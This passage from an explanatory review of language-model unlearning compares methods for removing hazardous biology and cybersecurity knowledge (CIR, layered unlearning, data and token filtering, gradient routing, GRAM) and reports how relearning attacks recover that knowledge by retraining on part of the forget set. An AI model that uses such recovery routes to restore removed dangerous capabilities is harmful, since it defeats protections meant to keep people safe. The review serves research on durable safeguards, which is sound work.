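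Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant components from the activations before calculating the forget loss. CIR removes them from the vectors that form the weight update, so a developer can use both. The table shows results for WMDP's biology questions, in per cent. The attacker retrained the model on 80 per cent of the questions, and the team measured accuracy on the rest.

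| Method | MMLU | Accuracy before retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1 | 64.0 | – |
| NPO | 51.9 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 45.5 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with CIR | 63.7 | 27.9 | 47.6 |
| RMU with CIR and MCU | 63.5 | 32.2 | 39.5 |
| MLP breaking | 58.7 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 64.8 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

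This is a useful outside test of CIR, though the team running it has its own method to promote. CIR almost eliminated the loss in MMLU. Its effect on relearning was large when the forget loss was MLP breaking but small when it was RMU. MCU then made forgetting more durable without much further loss of ability. On cybersecurity, it cut the accuracy regained through retraining from 17.0 to 5.7 points, but half of that improvement was because the model had forgotten less to begin with. Accuracy after retraining therefore fell by only 5.6 points, from 37.2 to 31.6.

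Xiao and colleagues therefore agree with Sondej and Yang about why forgetting is easy to reverse. Their evidence isn't fully independent, because they used Sondej and Yang's loss and method of filtering the questions. They also analysed directions shared within the forget set, so their results are weaker evidence on whether the same directions cause the damage to retained knowledge.

### Pushing activations apart

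A third team also blames overlap, but tries to reduce it instead of working around it. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term called CLReg to an existing unlearning loss:

−2τ × average of log σ((z·z⁺ − z·z⁻)/τ)

The vector z is the average activation for a forget-set text, scaled to length 1. z⁺ comes from a paraphrase of that text, and z⁻ from a text in the retain set. The function σ(x) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to the difference. Minimising the term moves the text's vector towards its paraphrase's vector and away from those of retained texts.

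On TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, adding CLReg to SimNPO cut the variance-based entanglement score from 20.2 to 5.9 and raised model utility from 0.67 to 0.70. But on MUSE's news articles, the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.48 to 0.42.

Tang and Khanna also separated the activations first, with no forget loss, and then ran ordinary SimNPO. This scored 0.771 on their combined measure of forgetting and utility, compared with 0.734 for SimNPO given the same total training. The result supports Wybitul and colleagues' earlier finding that less entangled models are easier to unlearn. But the separation stage had already halved the model's tendency to complete the answers it was meant to forget, so it wasn't a neutral starting point.

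CLReg slowed relearning with GradDiff and with SimNPO, but not with NPO, where the model relearned very little even without CLReg. Xiao's account suggests that the protection might be limited because CLReg pushes all the forget-set texts away from the retain set, and retraining on a few of them could reverse this shared change for the rest. Tang and Khanna describe CLReg as slowing relearning, not preventing it.

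### A flat or distant solution

Other methods leave the direction of the update open and try to make the final weights hard to move back. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, use sharpness-aware minimisation. In place of F(θ), the training minimises

max F(θ + δ), over all changes δ of length at most ρ

At each step, the method estimates the small change δ to the current weights θ that would restore the target most, then calculates the unlearning gradient at θ + δ. This favours weights around which the loss F is flat. For example, if F rises by ½cδ² when the weights move a distance δ from the solution, a movement of 0.1 raises F by 0.5 when the curvature c is 100, but by only 0.005 when c is 1.

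Fan and colleagues report that sharpness-aware minimisation consistently improves resistance to relearning on WMDP and MUSE. Two competing teams have since found much less benefit. In the RepSelect paper's biology test, adding it to NPO left an answer probability of 15.6 per cent after retraining, slightly worse than the 14.8 per cent for NPO alone, though the team reused NPO's settings without tuning the combination. Xiao and colleagues found that it lowered NPO's accuracy after retraining from 66.7 to 61.9 per cent on biology but raised it from 57.1 to 57.7 per cent on cybersecurity. On their biology task, the model scored 53.4 on MMLU, almost 12 points below the original, so sharpness-aware minimisation did little to prevent the damage NPO usually causes.

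One possible reason for the weak results is that the method defends against one small step, while an attacker can take hundreds. Weight divergence regularisation seeks more distance. It minimises

R(θ) − λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where R is the retain loss and θ₀ stands for the original weights. The hope is that a short retraining run can't cover the distance back.

However, distance alone doesn't guarantee forgetting. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 moves the weights a long way without changing any output. The loss also has no term for the target, so nothing directs the movement towards it. In the experiment by Wybitul and colleagues, weight divergence damaged performance on retained text far more than RMU did. The experiment measured this damage, which is separate from how well the forgetting lasts.

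### Forgetting in layers

Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, 2025) accept that unlearning may only suppress knowledge, and try to make the suppression harder to undo. They suggest that ordinary unlearning creates one mechanism that inhibits everything in the forget set, so retraining on any part of the set disables the mechanism for the whole set.

The method divides the forget set into parts, for example A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. Each stage also uses the ordinary retain set. Because the first stage must suppress A without suppressing B, it should create an inhibitor that retraining on B does not remove.

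In a small classification task with two parts, A and B, retraining on B after ordinary unlearning brought accuracy on A back to 93 per cent. After layered unlearning, the same retraining brought it to only 30 per cent. The protection worked in only one direction, since retraining on A restored accuracy on B to 96 per cent. Layered unlearning with RMU gave similar one-way protection in Zephyr-7B, a language model. An attacker who has examples from A can therefore recover much of B.

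The barrier was also weaker when the attacker trained on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. With layered RMU, this raised the recovered accuracy by a further 10 per cent on average when the attacker used later parts to recover earlier ones. Qian and colleagues accepted unlearned models that had lost up to 10 per cent of their accuracy on the retain set, a much larger loss than CIR or RepSelect needed. They also ran the tests of layered unlearning themselves.

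### Copying the answers into another network

Distillation avoids the search for a safe update direction by discarding the old weights. The developer first unlearns the target in the usual way, then trains a second network, the student, to match the unlearned model's output probabilities. If the student starts from random weights, it cannot learn knowledge that the unlearned model has completely suppressed.

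In the earlier model with a shared control g and stored facts aᵢ, suppressing the facts sets g to 0 but leaves every aᵢ at 4, so each answer has a probability of 0.5. A student with g = 1 and every aᵢ at 0 gives the same answers. Training it to copy them does not push any aᵢ up, so restoring g later would not recover the facts.

In practice, suppression is less complete. Many unlearned models in Shone and Dunlap's audit still ranked the right answer first, and a student that closely copies such a model's probabilities may learn what remains of the knowledge. The student also keeps only the abilities that the copied outputs teach it, so it can inherit any damage from the first unlearning step.

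The main obstacle is compute. Sondej and colleagues call distillation into a fresh network effective, but put its cost at about that of pretraining, and they left it out of their comparison. A cheaper version starts the student from a partly noised copy of the unlearned model:

θ' = (1 − α)θ + α × random noise

With α = 0.5, each stored fact in the small model would shrink from 4 to about 2, ignoring the noise. Restoring g to 1 would give a probability of about 0.88 instead of 0.98. With α = 0.9, the probability would be about 0.60. The noise weakens everything else to the same degree, so distillation must rebuild more useful knowledge when the removal is more thorough.

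## Can a network be trained so that parts of it can be removed cleanly?

A developer training a new model has two options besides unlearning. The first is data filtering, which leaves the subject out of the training data. The second is to let the model learn the subject but control where in the network it is stored, so that part can be deleted later. Researchers usually judge the second approach by how closely the resulting model matches one trained on filtered data.

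### Leaving a subject out

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several language models from scratch, with and without documents related to biological threats. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and learned from 550 billion tokens.

The team reduced the compute needed for labelling by filtering in two stages. A keyword search first cleared every document with fewer than two terms from a list of suspicious words, which was about 92 per cent of the collection. A small classifier then checked the rest. The classifier used an estimated 0.83 per cent as much compute as training the model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 processors. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keyword search had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the main training documents. Labelling data to build the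 classifier took additional work, since it learned from about 198,000 documents, some of them labelled by experts.

The team tested the models on WMDP's biology questions. It first removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full set. When the filtered models had to rate each option separately, they did no better than chance. The team found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

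The filtered models also resisted relearning when the team retrained them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. Their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of models given the best existing protections after training. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, disrupts the activations produced by hazardous text.

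EleutherAI's team accepts that 10,000 steps is not a high barrier in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. The team suggests good training text may be harder to obtain than compute. Creating the WMDP questions and datasets cost over $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless by design.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for habits than for knowledge. In earlier studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. EleutherAI's team suspects that this is because a model needs precise facts from a small number of documents to answer a technical question, but can be rude or comply with a harmful request without such specific knowledge.

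### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A mostly harmless document may contain a few sentences on the unwanted subject. Filtering out the whole document loses the harmless text, but keeping it lets the model learn from those sentences. GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from short French phrases in English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, avoid this choice by filtering individual tokens. The training loss becomes

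L = −Σ kₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the probability the model gives to token t. The factor kₜ is 0 if a classifier has flagged the token and 1 otherwise. The model still reads the flagged tokens as context, but it doesn't learn to predict them. A stricter version also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, trying to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. At the same loss on medical text, filtering out individual tokens did less damage to biology than filtering out whole documents. The advantage of token filtering was greatest in the largest model. With the stricter version of token filtering, that model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. The largest token-filtered models scored around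 chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable drop in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford labelled every token with a small fraction of the compute used for pretraining. They used sparse autoencoder features to label a sample of text, then trained a classifier on those labels to label the rest. Mistakes in the labels made filtering less effective. A developer can compensate by flagging tokens more readily, but this also removes more harmless text, so the model needs more training to reach the same general ability.

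In these experiments, the token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did, although some researchers worry that a model without knowledge of a subject will not recognise the questions it should refuse.

### Gradient routing

A filtered model has one fixed gap in its knowledge, so a developer who wants to withhold virology from the public but provide it to a vaccine laboratory needs two models. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to get both models from a single training run.

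Training has a forward pass, in which the network makes its prediction, and a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. Gradient routing changes only the backward pass. Like surgical fine-tuning, it multiplies the gradients by a mask, but its mask depends on the training text. For text about the unwanted subject, the mask is 1 for a reserved group of neurons and 0 for the other neurons in the same layers. The whole network still helps predict the text, but in those layers only the reserved neurons learn from it.

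Cloud and colleagues used this idea for unlearning in three steps:

1. They added extra neurons to some layers of a new, untrained network.
2. They trained the network on all the data. For selected tokens in the forget set, they lowered the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, sometimes below zero, which pushes those neurons away from the right prediction.
3. They deleted the extra neurons and briefly trained the network on the retain set to repair any damage.

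One test of gradient routing used a 28-million-weight model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the total. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed the subject better than every alternative tested, including data filtering.

The method can also separate behaviours, at least in a very simple setting. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a network to move around a grid containing two kinds of target, diamonds and ghosts. They routed diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking to different modules, and could then steer the network towards diamonds by deleting the ghost module. This worked even when only 1 per cent of the training data had labels.

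### How unlabelled examples end up in the reserved part

Gradient routing can beat filtering, even though a developer could use the same labels to remove the text altogether. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the reserved neurons have learned about a subject from labelled examples, the network tends to learn unlabelled examples of that subject there too.

One of their experiments shows this with related words. While training a model with 303 million weights, they routed the word "California" to one dimension of its activations. Afterwards, the words most closely associated with that dimension included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento, none of which they had routed.

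A calculation with two neurons suggests why. Suppose labelled virology text has trained a reserved neuron to respond to the subject with an activation of 0.9, while an ordinary neuron responds with 0.1. The network then trains on an unlabelled virology text, with both neurons free to learn. Gradient descent changes each neuron's outgoing weight in proportion to its activation. The effect on the output is that change multiplied by the activation again, so the two neurons contribute 0.81 and 0.01 units of improvement. Deleting the reserved neuron would therefore remove about 99 per cent of what the network had just learned from the text. Real subjects activate many neurons and the division is less extreme. The effect also reinforces itself, because each new example strengthens the neuron that already responds most.

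### Selective gradient masking

Selective gradient masking, which Wybitul and colleagues used to vary entanglement, is a stricter version of gradient routing from December 2025. Masking gradients at the activations, as in the original method, also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and still lets labelled text alter some weights outside the reserved part. Shilov and colleagues instead calculate all the gradients normally, then discard those for weights that the text should not change. The rules depend on the label:

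| Training text | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the unwanted subject | Whole network | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as other subjects | Reserved part switched off | Everything outside the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

Under the rule for other subjects, the network has to predict some of the text on those subjects without the reserved part, which prepares it for that part's deletion. After training, the developer deletes the reserved part by setting its weights to zero.

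To measure how much knowledge leaks into the rest of the network, the team trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. If a data filter missed the same text, the model would learn from all of it.

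Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, though even the largest is tiny by current standards. The method also made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, its English loss was about the same as that of a model trained on filtered data that had completed 80 per cent of its training.

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring how strongly each kind of text would change each part of the network. Spanish text affected the reserved weights much more than English text did, as the theory predicts. But both languages produced changes of similar size in the remaining weights, so size alone does not explain why so little Spanish leaked into them. The team suggests that the direction of the changes also matters.

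The Wikipedia experiment used labels with natural errors. The reserved part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer. The experiment compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed adjacent subjects such as medicine. For any given loss on other subjects, selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. It kept more knowledge of the adjacent subjects than the strict filter, but less than the weak one. General knowledge declined slightly, equivalent to losing 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute.

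The removal also lasted. The team retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model originally had:

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained roughly 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would need about two thirds as much biology text as the model first learned from. This is consistent with the knowledge being mostly gone. Some of the resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker overall. When the team compared the model with less-trained filtered models that had the same general loss, its relearning curve eventually matched that of the weak filter.

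### One module for each subject

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) extends the approach to several subjects at once, using a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Most of the team works at AE Studio, a technology company, and collaborated with researchers at Anthropic.

GRAM adds a small group of neurons to the feed-forward component of every layer for each subject that the developer may want to switch off. A subject's module consists of all the neurons added for it. For an input h, the output of the component is

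E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h)

E₁ is the core component, which is always active. Each other component is a module for one subject, and its switch m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off.

During training, a batch of virology text passes through the core and the virology module. The module always learns from it, but the core does so only sometimes. For most batches of general text, only the core is active. For the rest, a randomly chosen module is also active and learns along with the core, so that general ability doesn't depend on which modules are on.

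Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the method by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the main experiments, these weights were also updated on a random 30 or 50 per cent of the virology batches, which improves general ability but weakens the separation.

### How close does GRAM come to filtering?

Roland and colleagues measure a model's performance with a compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's full training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 means the two models perform equally well, and 0.5 means the tested model is as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training.

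The ratio can make a difference look larger than it does in the loss, because loss falls slowly late in training. If loss is proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a model with a ratio of 0.5 has a loss only 7 per cent higher. That increase may still reflect a lot of missing knowledge, since specialist terms make up a small share of most text.

The first test used a model with 26 million weights and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The table gives average compute ratios, and the last column shows the ratios after retraining on a small sample of the removed topics.

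| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Even the filtered models score 0.78 on topics they never saw, because children's stories are predictable in mostly the same ways. GRAM nearly matches filtering in every column. MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forget set, loses nearly all its effect after retraining.

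Given a story opening about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside his home, GRAM wrote about an alien when the module for alien encounters was on. With the module off, it wrote about tiny robots working in the fields.

A more realistic test used models with 800 million weights and four specialist subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The models learned from 16 billion general tokens and about 40 million on each specialist subject. The team compared five versions, one with no specialist subject and four with one each. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on general text, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed. GRAM produced all five versions from one training run, whereas filtering needed five runs, so GRAM used a fifth as much compute.

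How much training GRAM saves depends on how many versions of the model a developer wants. A developer who only needs a model without virology knowledge can filter the data and train once, so GRAM saves nothing. With four modules, filtering would require a separate training run for each of the 16 possible combinations.

LoRA adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. With LoRA, the developer trains a model on general data alone, freezes it and then trains a separate adapter for each specialist subject. Keeping the subjects apart may therefore matter more than GRAM's way of doing so. But when the team switched on all four subjects together, the LoRA adapters interfered with each other, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same, although it had never trained with all its modules active.

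GRAM had a larger advantage when labels were missing. The team hid half the labels from models with 400 million weights and let every part of GRAM learn from the unlabelled text, while filtering and LoRA had to treat that text as general data. With the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

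This supports the idea of absorption, but the team hid the labels at random. A real classifier is more likely to miss certain kinds of document, such as those that use unusual terms. If a module doesn't learn to respond to such documents from the labelled examples, it may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues list labels with non-random errors among the questions for future research.

### Results from 50 million to 5 billion weights

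The team also trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, using more training data for larger models. At each size, it compared GRAM with one filtered model trained on general text and virology. GRAM still closely matched filtering, and the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew.

The team suggests that small models learn mostly general features of language, which they can get from any text, while larger models learn more that is specific to a subject and so lose more when that subject is absent.

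These results have some weaknesses. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and at 5 billion weights GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology with the module on. The researchers attribute this to a change in how they combined gradients from small batches, and do not treat it as a real improvement.

Compute ratios also compare each model with an unfiltered model of the same size. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The risk of misuse depends on this absolute ability rather than on the gap between a filtered model and an unfiltered one.

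The evidence that resistance to retraining improves with size is weaker still. At every size, the attacker had about half a million tokens on each removed subject. That was roughly a fifth of the text on the subject in the smallest model's training data, but about 0.2 per cent for the largest model. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from giving the attacker relatively less text. The experiment also provides little evidence about an attacker with as much text as the one in *Deep Ignorance*, who had about 600 times more.

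### The subjects have to be chosen first

To separate knowledge during training, a developer must decide in advance which subjects may need to be removed. If a new danger appears after training, or a person asks a company to delete their data, there will usually be no module to remove. LoRA adapters have the same limitation, because removing an adapter only removes a subject if the frozen model had not already learned it.

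Absorption partly answers this objection, since a module can capture related material that nobody labelled. Developers can also create more modules. On the children's stories, GRAM still separated kept and removed topics when modules increased from 4 to 20, although removal became slightly less effective. Roland and colleagues mention a similar method by Ghosal and colleagues that isolates many individual facts. Neither approach helps with a subject that nobody thought to include, so developers would still need ways to change a finished model.

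### Neighbouring subjects may suffer

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that when unwanted and useful abilities overlap substantially, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly with any method. Anthropic makes the same point about data filtering.

GRAM lets a developer balance keeping general knowledge against removing the target by changing how often the core learns from specialist text. On the children's stories, raising this from never to always improved the compute ratio for general stories from 0.90 to 0.97. But it also raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, which means that much less of the target was removed. This is the same retain–forget trade-off, but the developer must choose the balance before training the model.

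The GRAM experiments don't show how much adjacent knowledge is lost. A single score covers all the general data, 83 per cent of which is web text, so a serious loss in immunology could barely change the score. The Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues provides better evidence because it measured adjacent subjects separately, but it used a much smaller model.

### A capable model might work out what is missing

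When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could keep learning and derive missing knowledge for themselves. Someone replied that the same question applies to data filtering, and that removal would still help because a model would have to process large amounts of virology text before it could give dangerous instructions. That would take compute, and a developer running the model could monitor the text and intervene.

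*Deep Ignorance* shows that the concern is justified when someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made it much harder to get correct answers this way. But none of the protections withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

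EleutherAI's team replies that the model adds little danger if the information is easy to find without it. The team also suggests that companies that run their own models could benefit by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive knowledge. The reply about monitoring is convincing for those companies, but not for models with public weights.

A model might also reconstruct missing facts by reasoning from its other knowledge. The models in these experiments were too weak to test this properly. Those in *Deep Ignorance* had no instruction tuning, and the GRAM models were evaluated only on how well they predicted text.

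### Would it work in a commercial model?

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its production models and is not sure it ever will. Roland and colleagues note that putting it into a commercial training system would take considerable work and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. They don't know whether the trends continue beyond 5 billion weights, or whether instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, which come after pretraining, would preserve the separation or gradually erase it.

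The proposal *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (November 2026) addresses some of these concerns. It would apply the idea to models that already divide their work among "experts", separate components that a router selects for each input. Developers would enforce the separation to varying degrees throughout training, including the later stages. For some specialised training, such as reinforcement learning on cybersecurity tasks, they might freeze everything except the relevant experts. They would then delete those experts and check that the dangerous ability had declined and that other abilities remained.
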